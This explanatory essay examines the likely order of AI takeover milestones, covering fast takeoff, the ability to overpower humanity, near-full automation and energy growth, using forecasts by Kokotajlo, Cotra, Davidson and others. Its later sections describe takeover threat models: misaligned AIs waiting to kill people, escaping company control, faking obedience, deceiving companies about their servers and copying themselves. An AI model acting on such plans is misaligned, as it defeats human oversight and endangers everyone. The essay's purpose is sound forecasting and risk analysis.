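# The order of events in AI takeover scenarios: fast takeoff, loss of human control, near-full automation and the growth of energy use

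## The milestones and why their order is disputed

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control of the world from people. Researchers who think this is possible usually describe four milestones: AI progress speeds up, AI systems become strong enough to defeat humanity, machines take over nearly all the work that people do, and industry grows far beyond its present size. They agree much less about the order of these milestones and the time between them. Some expect machines to spread through the economy for decades before they outmatch people. Others think AI could become able to defeat humanity while most farms, shops and offices still look much as they do today.

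### The 2023 exchange

*AI Timelines*, a three-hour written dialogue on the forum LessWrong in November 2023, compared forecasts about AI. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, asked Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Daniel Kokotajlo of OpenAI and Ege Erdil of the research institute Epoch to forecast two dates. The first was the year when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. The second was the year when humanity "or its descendants" would consume 1000 times as much energy as in 2023.

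The median answers to the first question ranged from 4 years to 40. Habryka warned that neither question measured AI risk well, and guessed that most people expected both events to come later than whatever they meant by their "timelines". The participants gave the energy question little attention that day. Erdil distrusted any argument that concluded energy use would rise a thousandfold within ten or twenty years, because the conclusion was so wild. Kokotajlo thought that how wild a conclusion seemed was a poor guide to whether it was true, and the two agreed to discuss remote work first.

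In the comments, Zach Stein-Perlman, an AI safety researcher, asked why Kokotajlo seemed to leave four years between 99% automation and the thousandfold rise in energy use. Stein-Perlman had pictured a fast takeoff (a sudden acceleration of AI progress), the death of all humans and 99% automation at around the same time, probably in that order, with huge gains in technology and energy use soon afterwards.

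Kokotajlo called this a good catch and tried to reconstruct his reasoning. He distinguished four milestones:

- (a) 99% of remote 2023 tasks automatable, which he took to be the thing the dialogue had forecast
- (b) 99% of all 2023 tasks automatable
- (c) 99% of all 2023 tasks automated
- (d) "overpower ability", or overpowering capability: the ability of AI systems to defeat humanity if they tried

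His best guess at the order was (a), (d), (b), (c), with the first three in the same year, possibly the same month, and (c) later. He reasoned that defeating humanity probably takes a general-purpose agent that can do difficult and original research, which is roughly what (a) describes. It probably does not take the sophisticated robots that (b) would require, and it certainly does not require that anyone has replaced the world's workers.

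Much of this order follows from the definitions. Milestone (c) cannot come before (b), because machines must be able to do work before they do it. Milestone (b) cannot come much before (a), because remote tasks are a subset of all tasks. It could come slightly before, since if a third of all tasks were remote, AI could manage 99% of all tasks and still fail at 3% of the remote ones. Kokotajlo adds the position of (d) and the length of the gaps between milestones, and these claims need evidence.

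Kokotajlo and Stein-Perlman also disagreed less than they seemed to. Stein-Perlman wrote of "99%-automation", but as another commenter pointed out, the forecast was for the year when AI *could* do the work. Part of the puzzling four-year gap is therefore the time between (a) and (c). Both expected AI to be able to defeat humanity before near-full automation. They differed on how long automation would take, and perhaps on when people would die. Kokotajlo remarked that a coalition of powerful misaligned AIs (AIs with goals their makers did not intend) would plausibly wait to kill people until it no longer needed them.

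Erdil's view in the dialogue differs from both. He expected a "boring process of engineering" in which AI substitutes for people on more and more tasks in the economy, until at some point it is better than people at everything. In this view, much of the automation happens visibly before AI surpasses people at everything.

### Capability and deployment

A task is automatable once AI systems could do it if deployed, and automated once AI systems or other machines actually do it in the economy. A remote task is one that a person can do entirely through a computer, so (a) does not require robots, while (b) includes physical work such as plumbing, nursing and fruit picking. Near-full automatability is another name for (b), and near-full automation for (c). Both count only tasks that people did in 2023, so a world could reach (c) with everyone still working, on tasks that nobody did in 2023.

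Cotra made the same distinction when she gave her odds on AI that could stand in for remote workers, saying she meant that such systems would exist, "regardless of whether we've rolled those drop-in replacements out everywhere". The gap between existence and deployment can differ from one part of the economy to another. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* sketches a slow scenario in which inertia, regulation and entrenched interests hold back adoption across the economy, while the major AI labs face few such barriers and do all they can to speed up their own work with AI. In that scenario, an observer who judged progress by adoption across the economy would miss much of the progress inside the labs.

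One objection is that capability may depend on deployment. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss Narayanan's idea that products such as self-driving cars and travel-booking agents have to fail under real conditions to learn from their failures. Collecting those failures takes time, and people may not want to be the test subjects. If most work is like this, AI cannot become able to do it long before being deployed to do it, so (b) comes late and the gap between (b) and (c) shrinks. Kokotajlo's order makes most sense if AI can learn most of what it needs inside the lab.

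Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it, and a fast takeoff lasts about a year or less. The usual mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI automates the research that improves AI. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this loop could overcome diminishing returns and speed up progress considerably. The loop can run in existing data centres.

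An industrial explosion is accelerating physical growth in which automated factories build more automated factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, treat it separately from the intelligence explosion and place a "technology explosion" between the two. The thousandfold rise in energy use is part of the industrial explosion.

Growth of this kind can be measured by its doubling time, which is how long a quantity such as robots, output or energy use takes to double. A thousandfold rise is about ten doublings. Doubling times from a young industry may be a poor guide to its later growth. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* points out that fast doubling in humanoid robots is much easier to sustain from a few hundred units to a few thousand than from 500,000 to a million. Energy growth also depends on the energy payback time, which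 is how long a source such as a solar panel takes to produce the energy used to build it. A power supply that has to fuel its own expansion cannot double much faster than that.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more familiar milestone, but it is too vague to settle an argument about order. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 on one definition and 2116 on another. Erdil expected the definitions to diverge as AI improved, with systems able to pass for human in casual conversation but still unable to hold an ordinary job. Cotra agreed in part, but thought the divergence would matter less because she expected AI to satisfy every plausible definition within a few years of satisfying the first.

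By January 2026, people were debating whether existing models already counted as AGI. The policy writer Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically met OpenAI's definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Cotra (2026) replied in *Self-sufficient AI* that the whole debate was unproductive and proposed a different milestone, a population of AIs that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Under the test in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, the AIs must be able to keep growing their own population after every human dies. Cotra thinks this milestone is nearly imminent, while Lee thinks it might never be reached.

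Milestone (c) is an imperfect measure of self-sufficiency because "99% of tasks" counts all tasks equally. If the last 1% includes a step that everything else depends on, an economy can be 99% automated and still collapse once people leave. A small, inefficient machine economy, however, might sustain itself long before machines do 99% of the world's work.

Later in 2026 Cotra set out a finer scale in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She imagines that every human leaves a sector and asks how much of its output would be lost. In farming the answer is 100%, just as it was in the year 1000, because tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters do not work on their own. Cotra guesses that if the farmers stayed and the machines went, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because farming needs both people and machines. Heavy dependence on machines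 therefore does not show that the machines could manage without people.

Call the first loss H, for the humans, and the second M, for the machines. Cotra's three thresholds are then:

| Threshold | Condition | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | H falls below 100% | Machines alone produce something, however badly |
| Parity | M is greater than H | Losing the AIs would hurt more than losing the people |
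| Supremacy | H is below zero | Output would rise if the people left |

Since M cannot exceed 100%, a sector at parity must have passed adequacy. Farming, with an H of 100%, has passed none of the three milestones, while chess has passed all of them. A computer playing alone wins the most chess games per dollar, because a human partner costs money and can at best match the computer by deferring to it on every move.

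Cotra thinks AI has probably not reached adequacy in AI research. If teams of AI agents replaced every human researcher, they would likely get stuck, and progress would stop within weeks. She is not certain, since tens of thousands of agents writing terrible code for years might advance the field a little. Adequacy, the first of her thresholds, could pass unnoticed, because no company would hand its research to AI as soon as AI could barely do it.

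Companies are more likely to notice parity, because it involves a choice between two things they pay for. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting organisation that Kokotajlo now runs, has a similar milestone for programming alone, called the Automated Coder. A company that had one would rather lay off its software engineers than stop using AI. Cotra's definition of "full automation of AI R&D" is somewhat stricter. It requires that the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%.

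She applies the scale to AI research and AI production. Production means the whole physical chain behind AI, including chip factories, the plants that make their equipment, and power stations. In her forecast, research passes all three thresholds first. The resulting AIs would need far less data to learn new skills, including operating robots and mining ore. For production to follow, the main remaining work would be installing AI in enough places and building enough machinery for it to control. Her order, like Kokotajlo's, puts thinking before physical work. However, her forecast relies on the assumption that skill in research carries over to mines and factories.

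Self-sufficiency belongs near the bottom of the production scale, at about adequacy. Cotra writes that at the top of the scale, humans would be worse than useless at any physical goal that an outside observer could check, countries would rely wholly on automated militaries, and AI systems could trivially take over the world "if they wanted to". AI systems would therefore be able to overpower humans by that point at the latest. Kokotajlo claims they would gain this ability much earlier, before robots can do most physical work.

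### Being able to take over, and doing it

Cotra's phrase "if they wanted to" distinguishes overpowering capability, which is the ability to take over, from a takeover, in which AI systems actually seize control. People might give AI systems that ability without a struggle, whether or not the systems go on to use it. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra observed that the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind give AI systems a growing part in safety work. Either people keep checking everything the AIs produce, which slows the work, or they stop checking and in effect "hand the AIs the power to take over".

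Loss of human control means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that decide what happens, and cannot regain that power. A takeover would cause it, but so might people gradually handing over decisions without any AI seizing power. The point of no return is the time after which people can no longer do much to change the outcome, and it may come before any visible takeover. Extinction could follow, but AI systems could also take control and leave people alive, for a while or indefinitely. Stein-Perlman's sequence omitted this possibility and went directly from takeoff to everyone's death.

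Suppose an AI system could defeat humanity but does nothing for now, as with Kokotajlo's waiting coalition. Milestone (d) has passed, but there has been no takeover, nobody has died, and the economy may look as it did a year before. Whether people still have control depends on what the system would do if they tried to switch it off, which they cannot easily observe. If it would comply, they have control, but only because the system lets them have it. If it would resist, it would win, so they have already lost control without knowing it.

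Suppose that machines do 99% of the work that was done in 2023, and that the AI systems in charge of them still follow instructions. Milestones (a), (b) and (c) have passed, and (d) very probably has too, but nobody has taken over anything. As long as people can retrain a system, shut it down or replace it, they have control, however little they work. But they may not be able to do these things in practice. If a government could not switch off the systems behind its food supply without starving its citizens, its power to do so would be mostly formal, unless it had a substitute ready.

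Neither case is a forecast, but together they show that (c) and (d) can each be reached without a takeover. The same capabilities can also lead to different outcomes. *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of AI development by Kokotajlo and Lifland, has two endings based on roughly the same premises. They first wrote one in which the race between developers continues, and then a more hopeful one.

### Which warnings would come in time

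The order of the milestones determines which warning signs people would see while they could still act on them. If Erdil is right, AI replaces people in one occupation after another, employment and output figures make the change hard to miss, and governments have years to respond before AI outmatches them. If Kokotajlo is right, those figures may show little when overpowering capability arrives, because (c) is still to come. The useful signs would then be inside AI companies: how much of the research AI does, how fast that research goes, and how the newest systems perform on tests of dangerous abilities. Outsiders see these signs late or not at all unless the companies publish them.

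The length of the gaps between milestones matters as much as their order. If (a), (d) and (b) fall in the same month, the arrival of AI that can do any remote job would hardly be a warning, because there would be no time to act on it. Kokotajlo and Stein-Perlman both put a thousandfold rise in energy use last, so on their accounts it would be useless as a warning. Stein-Perlman said he did not think that anything after a fast takeoff or human extinction mattered for present decisions.

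Cotra returned to the problem in a later comment under the dialogue by Habryka and colleagues. She wrote that most people expect a technology to go from slightly useful to very useful to them long before it is powerful enough to kill them. In her view, AI was following that course for programmers but few others, and she still got almost no use out of it. She had some sympathy for people who heard the warnings and saw nothing of the kind in their own lives. Kokotajlo replied that even in 2021 he had expected widely useful AI assistants only a year or two before superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. On his view, someone who waits for a good assistant before worrying about a takeover will start worrying only about a year or two before superintelligence.

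## Whether fast takeoff comes before near-full automation

Stein-Perlman put a fast takeoff first in the sequence, while Kokotajlo left it out of his four milestones. Whether takeoff comes before near-full automation depends partly on how "takeoff" is defined, and researchers have used the word for quite different lengths of time.

### What counts as takeoff

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model of takeoff, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, for Open Philanthropy. He measured takeoff as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate 100%, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" meant that the switch would be profitable and that organisations could make it within a year if they gave it priority. There also had to be enough chips to run all the AI workers. Cognitive tasks included everything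 a person could do remotely, plus the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber working out where a leak is.

Under Davidson's definition, takeoff ends when all cognitive work can be automated. Near-full automation also requires robots and actual deployment, so takeoff almost has to finish first. The exception would be a world where machines did 99% of all tasks but still could not do a few cognitive ones. The definition therefore nearly settles the order, and the open question is how long takeoff lasts.

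Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence, a period that begins roughly where Davidson's ends. Davidson guessed that this later period would last less than a year, because human-level AI would multiply the effort going into AI software more than tenfold. A takeoff that short could start after AI was able to do all cognitive work and end before most employers had replaced any workers with it.

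Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an "intelligence explosion" as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. This definition covers only the speed of progress, not how many jobs AI can do when the acceleration begins. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) places the start of self-amplifying improvement at a stability boundary in the research process, and explicitly not at any particular level of intelligence. If takeoff means this kind of acceleration, it can begin while there are still many jobs AI can't do.

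Vladimir Nesov, who writes on LessWrong, has argued that fast takeoff might come before near-full automation. An AI that was unfit for half of all remote jobs might still be able to do the research needed to fix its own defects. For example, a system might design and run good experiments on neural networks but be unable to learn an unfamiliar job over several weeks, as a new employee does. It could study why it fails to learn on the job. If it found a remedy, the other half of remote work might be automated quickly, but the burst of research would have come first.

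The argument fails if the missing abilities are ones that research needs. A system that cannot learn from weeks of experience may also be unable to finish a research project that lasts for months. But there are reasons to expect AI research to be automated early. As Chan and colleagues point out, the work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data on how they do it. In many of Davidson's simulations, AI could already do most research tasks by the time it could do 20% of the tasks in the whole economy. Because research reached the 20% mark earlier, its median time from 20% to 100% was longer, at 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research compared with 2.9 years for tasks in the whole economy.

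### The software feedback loop

A feedback loop in software would drive such a burst. Software here means training algorithms, data and anything else that can be improved without more or better chips. Each improvement lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, which then improve the software further. Older technologies also had feedback loops, such as engineers using computers to design computer chips, but people did much of the work in each cycle. If AI research were fully automated, the loop could continue without human work.

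Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Whether progress speeds up or fades depends on which effect is stronger. Researchers express the balance as r, the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To double software quality once, cumulative research must therefore grow to 2^(1/r) times its current level. If AI does all the research, the amount done per month rises in proportion to software quality. Each doubling then requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the AI workforce does research twice as fast, so the doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

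Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 60 months |
| 0.5 | 2 | 512 years |

With r = 2, the second doubling takes a little over four months, the third takes three months, and the tenth takes about eight days. Ten doublings make the software about 1000 times as good, an improvement of three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). That is about one jump of the size that separated GPT-2 from GPT-3, using the conversion in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). One such jump might or might not take AI from human level to far beyond it.

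These figures depend on strong assumptions: that AI does all of the research, that r stays constant and, above all, that a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't slow the research. The last doublings also have to happen implausibly fast. Taken literally, r = 2 would give infinitely many doublings in under 21 months, so the formula has to fail before then.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this problem to the time each trip round the loop takes. However large the gain per trip, growth cannot become infinite by a finite date unless the time per trip shrinks towards zero, though it could still be faster than exponential without that. Training a new frontier model takes about three months, so only four runs fit in a year, one after another. If every doubling in the r = 2 example needed its own three-month run, ten doublings would take about 34 months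 instead of 20. The true delay is probably smaller, because a single run can include several doublings and developers can improve a model after its main training in much less time.

The length of the first doubling matters as much as r. If it takes six months, even r = 3.6 gives ten doublings in about 15 months, which is too slow for a takeoff of a year or less. But the first doubling after full automation could be much shorter than the doublings before it, because AI could greatly enlarge the research workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate around ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) per day. Models in one test of AI research skill used about 500,000 tokens for the equivalent of a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million,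 whereas frontier companies employ thousands of people.

More researchers would not speed up progress in proportion, because many would duplicate each other's work or wait for results. But if they cut the first doubling to a month, ten doublings would take ten months at r = 1, with no acceleration after the initial jump. At r = 0.5, the first three doublings would take seven months and the fourth another eight, so progress would speed up briefly and then slow down. A fast takeoff can therefore happen with r at 1, and may not happen even with r well above 1.

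### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used historical data to estimate r in three subfields of AI research and got central values from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals were wide, and two of the three extended below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of people who had published in each subfield, which leaves out people elsewhere whose ideas the subfield borrowed.

Chan and colleagues turn these estimates into a forecast with two parameters. λ measures how much faster progress goes when the research workforce grows, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Averaging over the subfields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so their ratio, r = λ/β, is about 1.4 and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. Starting from a recent doubling time of about 4.5 months, progress would reach ten times today's pace in about 17 months.

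The λ value of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. In the standard version of the model, as Ord sets it out, λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. If r stays at 1.4 and λ drops to 1, as in the table above, the 17 months become about 23. That is still a striking acceleration, but its speed depends a lot on λ, which nobody has measured well.

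Estimates of r could also be wrong in either direction. Computing power grew rapidly during the years that the data cover, so some gains attributed to better software may have come from larger computers. The true r with a fixed stock of chips would then be lower. But r could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and treat a more capable AI as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. If a brilliant researcher can do what no number of mediocre researchers could, the loop is stronger than the estimates imply. Forethought reports a central estimate of 1.2 from Davidson and a colleague, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both progress that quickly fizzles out and an explosion.

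### The 2023 model and what has changed

Davidson's 2023 model covered the period leading up to full automation, when he thought a fast takeoff was most likely to begin. It measured progress in effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms that use it. His best guess was that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would require 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one able to do 20% of them. He considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

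Davidson then asked how fast developers would cross that gap. With human effort and investment alone, a simple calculation gave eight years, and a more careful simulation with extra bottlenecks gave twelve. Letting AI contribute to research and the economy along the way cut this to five. When he ran the simulation many times with different inputs, the median was about three years. The median gap in those runs was about 2000 times, smaller than his best guess, because the gap can't be large if human-level AI needs little compute. He put about 25% on a takeoff of under a year, and about 15% if progress had no sudden jumps.

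Davidson made these forecasts when, by his reckoning, AI could automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. Progress has since been faster than the pace his model started from. He assumed that software doubled in quality about once a year, whereas Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months. Forethought put the doubling time of effective training compute, from software and hardware together, at about three months in 2025. At that pace, a 10,000-fold increase takes 40 months without any feedback loop, compared with eight years in the simple 2023 calculation. However, the size of the gap is still a guess, and a larger gap would cancel the gain in speed.

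Davidson has moved to the research institute Forethought, where his work with Eth and others is mostly about what happens after AI has taken over AI research.

### Chips and factories

If the software loop proves too weak, AI could still improve the hardware it runs on. Forethought distinguishes three loops:

| Loop | Work that AI must take over | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth |
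|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | Training new models (months) | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, manufacturers and equipment makers | Refitting factories and making new chips (many months) | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Mining, transport, and building and running factories | Building new factories (years) | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude |

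Forethought calls its numbers very rough. The probabilities leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, and the last growth figure assumes energy is captured on Earth. Harnessing all the sun's output would add another nine orders of magnitude.

Unlike the software loop, the chip technology and chip production loops depend on physical industry. The chip technology loop needs chip factories, but human workers can keep running them, so AI only has to take over the thinking. The chip production loop needs robots that can mine ore and construct buildings.

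The order of takeoff and automation therefore depends on which feedback loop is strong enough. If software is enough, takeoff can come while nearly all physical work and most office work go on as before. If it takes software and chip technology together, which Forethought gives about a 75% chance of accelerating, AI must first master semiconductor research, which is varied and poorly documented, but most of the economy can still lag behind. If takeoff has to wait for chip production, AI must already be able to do much of the world's mining, construction and factory work, and robots that can do this can probably do a great deal of other manual labour. Near-full automation would then be possible before takeoff got far, and it might actually happen soon after that, depending on how quickly a robot industry can grow.

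Mixed outcomes are also possible. In one scenario that Forethought considers fairly plausible, a software explosion runs for about three orders of magnitude and then slows, after which the hardware loops pick up gradually. There would then be a takeoff of sorts before near-full automation and another at around the time of near-full automation.

### Computing power for experiments

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research depends on experiments, which need computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that in 2024 OpenAI spent about 10% of its research computing on the final training runs of its models and about 90% on experiments. If a company suddenly had millions of AI researchers but no more chips, each would get a tiny share of the computing power for testing ideas, and running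 the AIs would also take up chips.

In a 2025 analysis of the limited data available, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu ruled out a software explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not change this result. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for an experiment also halves the compute needed for frontier training, so developers train a model twice as large and need larger experiments to learn anything about it.

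No one knows whether experiments have to grow like this. Researchers already predict the behaviour of large models from very small ones, and a huge AI workforce might get better at this or find improvements that need no experiments. But the value of some ideas only becomes clear at full scale. Whitfill and Wu also tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but the result was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a cheap way to learn more would be to ask research managers at AI companies how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

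Progress in algorithms may also depend on growing computing power. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brings large gains when computing power is plentiful and fairly small ones when it is not. If most good ideas are like that, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips could keep finding better algorithms but gain less and less from them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this pattern may reflect what developers have been looking for. Because their computing power kept growing, they had good reason to look for algorithms that work best at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for algorithms that help without more computing power, and find them.

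Partial automation can also produce spurts of progress that stall. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half of the computing power. If AI makes the first process vastly more efficient but cannot improve the second, progress would be rapid at first but would stop once training took about half as much computing power as before.

### Evidence from 2026

The automation of AI research has moved very fast. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index tracks how much of the company's research its AI models complete with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic also says that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. These are the company's own figures, and its own models made the ratings for the index.

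A high share does not imply a matching speed-up. If the 26% took no time and the rest went no faster, research would speed up by about 35%. Chan and colleagues describe the AI progress of the last few years as "rapid but largely steady", which is compatible with even a rapidly rising index. One measure of progress did accelerate. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, tracked by the testing organisation METR, doubled every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. But the acceleration came before AI wrote much of the code at AI companies, so automated research is unlikely to have caused it.

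Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop more directly. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up with no growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Such an acceleration does not require full automation. They estimate that it would begin once each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks, raised research productivity by at least 15%. For scale, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

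To see how close AI is to the 15% threshold, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. In a survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. At the start of the period, AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the threshold. The authors think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower. They also think the gain per point has been rising, and they do not rule out that AI will cross the threshold soon.

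The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. It is based on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but one recent estimate that the authors list is ten times. If that estimate is right and research effort still triples each year, the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the 9% from the survey. Research effort may also be growing faster than the authors assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The evidence somewhat favours the view that no self-sustaining acceleration had begun.

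Chan and colleagues similarly judge that the productivity gains had not yet crossed the threshold but that newer systems were probably approaching it. The paper's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Their agreement shows that senior people inside and outside AI companies take an intelligence explosion seriously. The paper adds less independent evidence, because Eth and Davidson also co-wrote it and its technical case relies on many of the same estimates of r.

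AI progress might accelerate only in some areas. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, it is more likely to accelerate on tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as optimising code, than across the broad range of work that the economy pays for. The feedback loop requires only the skills that improve algorithms. AI companies could then see rapid advances in software and mathematics that looked like takeoff to people inside them, while AI was still bad at many ordinary jobs.

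Nesov's scenario requires a way out of that narrow range, and Cunningham and colleagues describe one. A system built to score well on benchmarks might accidentally discover algorithms that learn from very few examples and keep learning after deployment. Many of the remaining remote jobs could then become automatable in quick succession. Without such a discovery, AI would have to learn much of the remaining work from slow and expensive experience in the world, and near-full automation could come many years after the burst in AI research.

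## Why the ability to overpower humanity might precede full automation

A burst of AI research could take place almost entirely in data centres, while people went on doing nearly all of the world's physical work. Kokotajlo thinks AI could become able to defeat humanity in that situation, before robots can do most of what people do with their hands. He gave his reasons in a few sentences of a forum comment. Written out as premises, they are:

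1. Overpowering humanity takes a general-purpose agent that can do difficult, original research.
2. An agent of that kind can already do nearly all remote tasks.
3. Overpowering humanity does not take the sophisticated robots that automating all physical tasks would take.
4. Robots of that kind will arrive later than the agent.

### What follows from the premises

Under premises 1 and 2, only a general research agent can defeat humanity, and every such agent can do nearly all remote tasks. AI would therefore be able to automate 99% of remote tasks (a) by the time it could overpower humanity (d). Under premise 4, (a) comes before AI can automate 99% of all tasks (b). Under premise 3, AI could reach (d) before (b).

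Kokotajlo draws a stronger conclusion. He thinks (d) comes before (b), which the four premises do not quite establish. They give one requirement for a takeover, but AI could meet it long before meeting the others. He also has to assume that AI systems could get whatever else they need, such as secure computers, money and armed force, before capable robots exist. He did not state this assumption, which is the easiest part of the argument to doubt.

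The premise about robots matters because a handful of capable robots would be enough to make physical tasks automatable, but a takeover by robots would require a great many. If AI systems could win only with a robot army, (d) would come well after (b), perhaps close to (c), when machines actually do nearly all the work.

The order also depends on how long an attempt may last. Suppose AI systems could defeat humanity, but only after three years of secretly gathering money and equipment. They could count as able to defeat humanity "if they tried" at the start of the three years, or only at the end. If the start counts, (d) could come before (b) even if the plan includes building the robots. Kokotajlo did not say which he meant.

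### Researchers that fail at ordinary jobs

Premise 2 is doubtful because 99% is a high threshold. Remote work includes teaching children over video, calming angry customers and learning the habits of an unfamiliar firm over several months. An AI might be excellent at AI research and computer security but still do some of these jobs badly. Nesov's imagined researcher, unfit for half of all remote jobs, would be an extreme case. If its research ability were enough to defeat humanity, the order would become (d), (a), (b).

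Kokotajlo's main point would still hold, since the ability to overpower humanity would still come before the automation of physical work. The difference in time might also be small. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, gave about a 50% chance that AI matching human AI researchers would produce several years' worth of progress within six to twelve months (80,000 Hours interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, July 2025). He thought there was a significant chance of very rapid progress even if the AI could do nothing except AI research. The systems produced by such a burst would be the ones able to overpower people, and they would probably be good at most remote work too.

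### Numbers in place of genius

In many accounts of AI takeover, the AI has abilities far beyond any person's, such as inventing weapons that nobody can counter or manipulating people so skillfully that nobody can resist. Some years before the interview, Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AIs with only human ability could also defeat humanity, by outnumbering people. By "defeat" he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He sets aside whether they would want to, and supposes that people have somehow built AIs that coordinate with each other against humanity.

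So many copies could run because training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years, or run about 300 million copies for a year each. That many AI workers would be more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

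Karnofsky took these figures from an older report by Cotra and applied them to a model arriving around 2036. Chan and colleagues more recently estimated that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, which is about one-fifteenth as many, although their estimate covers only one company. Either number would make a formidable workforce, but the companies that own the computers decide what most of the copies do. To use their numbers against humanity, the AIs would have to escape the companies' control or only appear to follow their instructions.

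Karnofsky agrees that switching off servers would hinder the AIs, but he expects a large population of them to find a way around this. They might recruit people to rent servers and buy property for them, so that on paper everything belonged to humans, or they might deceive a company about what its own machines were doing. A fairly small protected site could house a huge number of AIs, which could then earn money, find more allies and develop weapons. Keeping AI scarce might not help much either, because if plenty of computing power were unused, a single escaped AI could copy itself and expand with little competition for the machines.

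This argument does not undermine premise 1. Karnofsky's AIs can do anything that a person working remotely can do, including research, so he still assumes generality but not superhuman skill. He also gives a reason to think that general agents would be *enough*, which Kokotajlo's premises leave open. If he is right, (d) follows soon after (a). His AIs spend some time gathering allies and property before they attack, so how soon depends on whether that preparation counts as part of trying.

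### A few decisive skills

Karnofsky doubts that AI that was poor at research could win by being very good at something else, such as breaking into computers or manipulating people. In the 80,000 Hours interview he said it was "very hard to imagine AIs taking over" while they did research and development worse than a good human team, even with plenty of resources and help. People would begin the conflict with most of the world's resources, and they would be defending. He argued that, historically, better technology is what has let small attackers overcome both disadvantages. He also thinks humans came to be in charge of the other animals by inventing things.

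He rated computer attacks and mass persuasion as lesser threats. Attacks on power grids and water plants have done little damage so far, and operators have generally restarted the equipment by hand within hours. He found even Russia's computer attacks on Ukraine underwhelming. A catastrophic attack would require AI that could replace a whole team of people with varied skills, and he suspected that by then other dangers would be greater.

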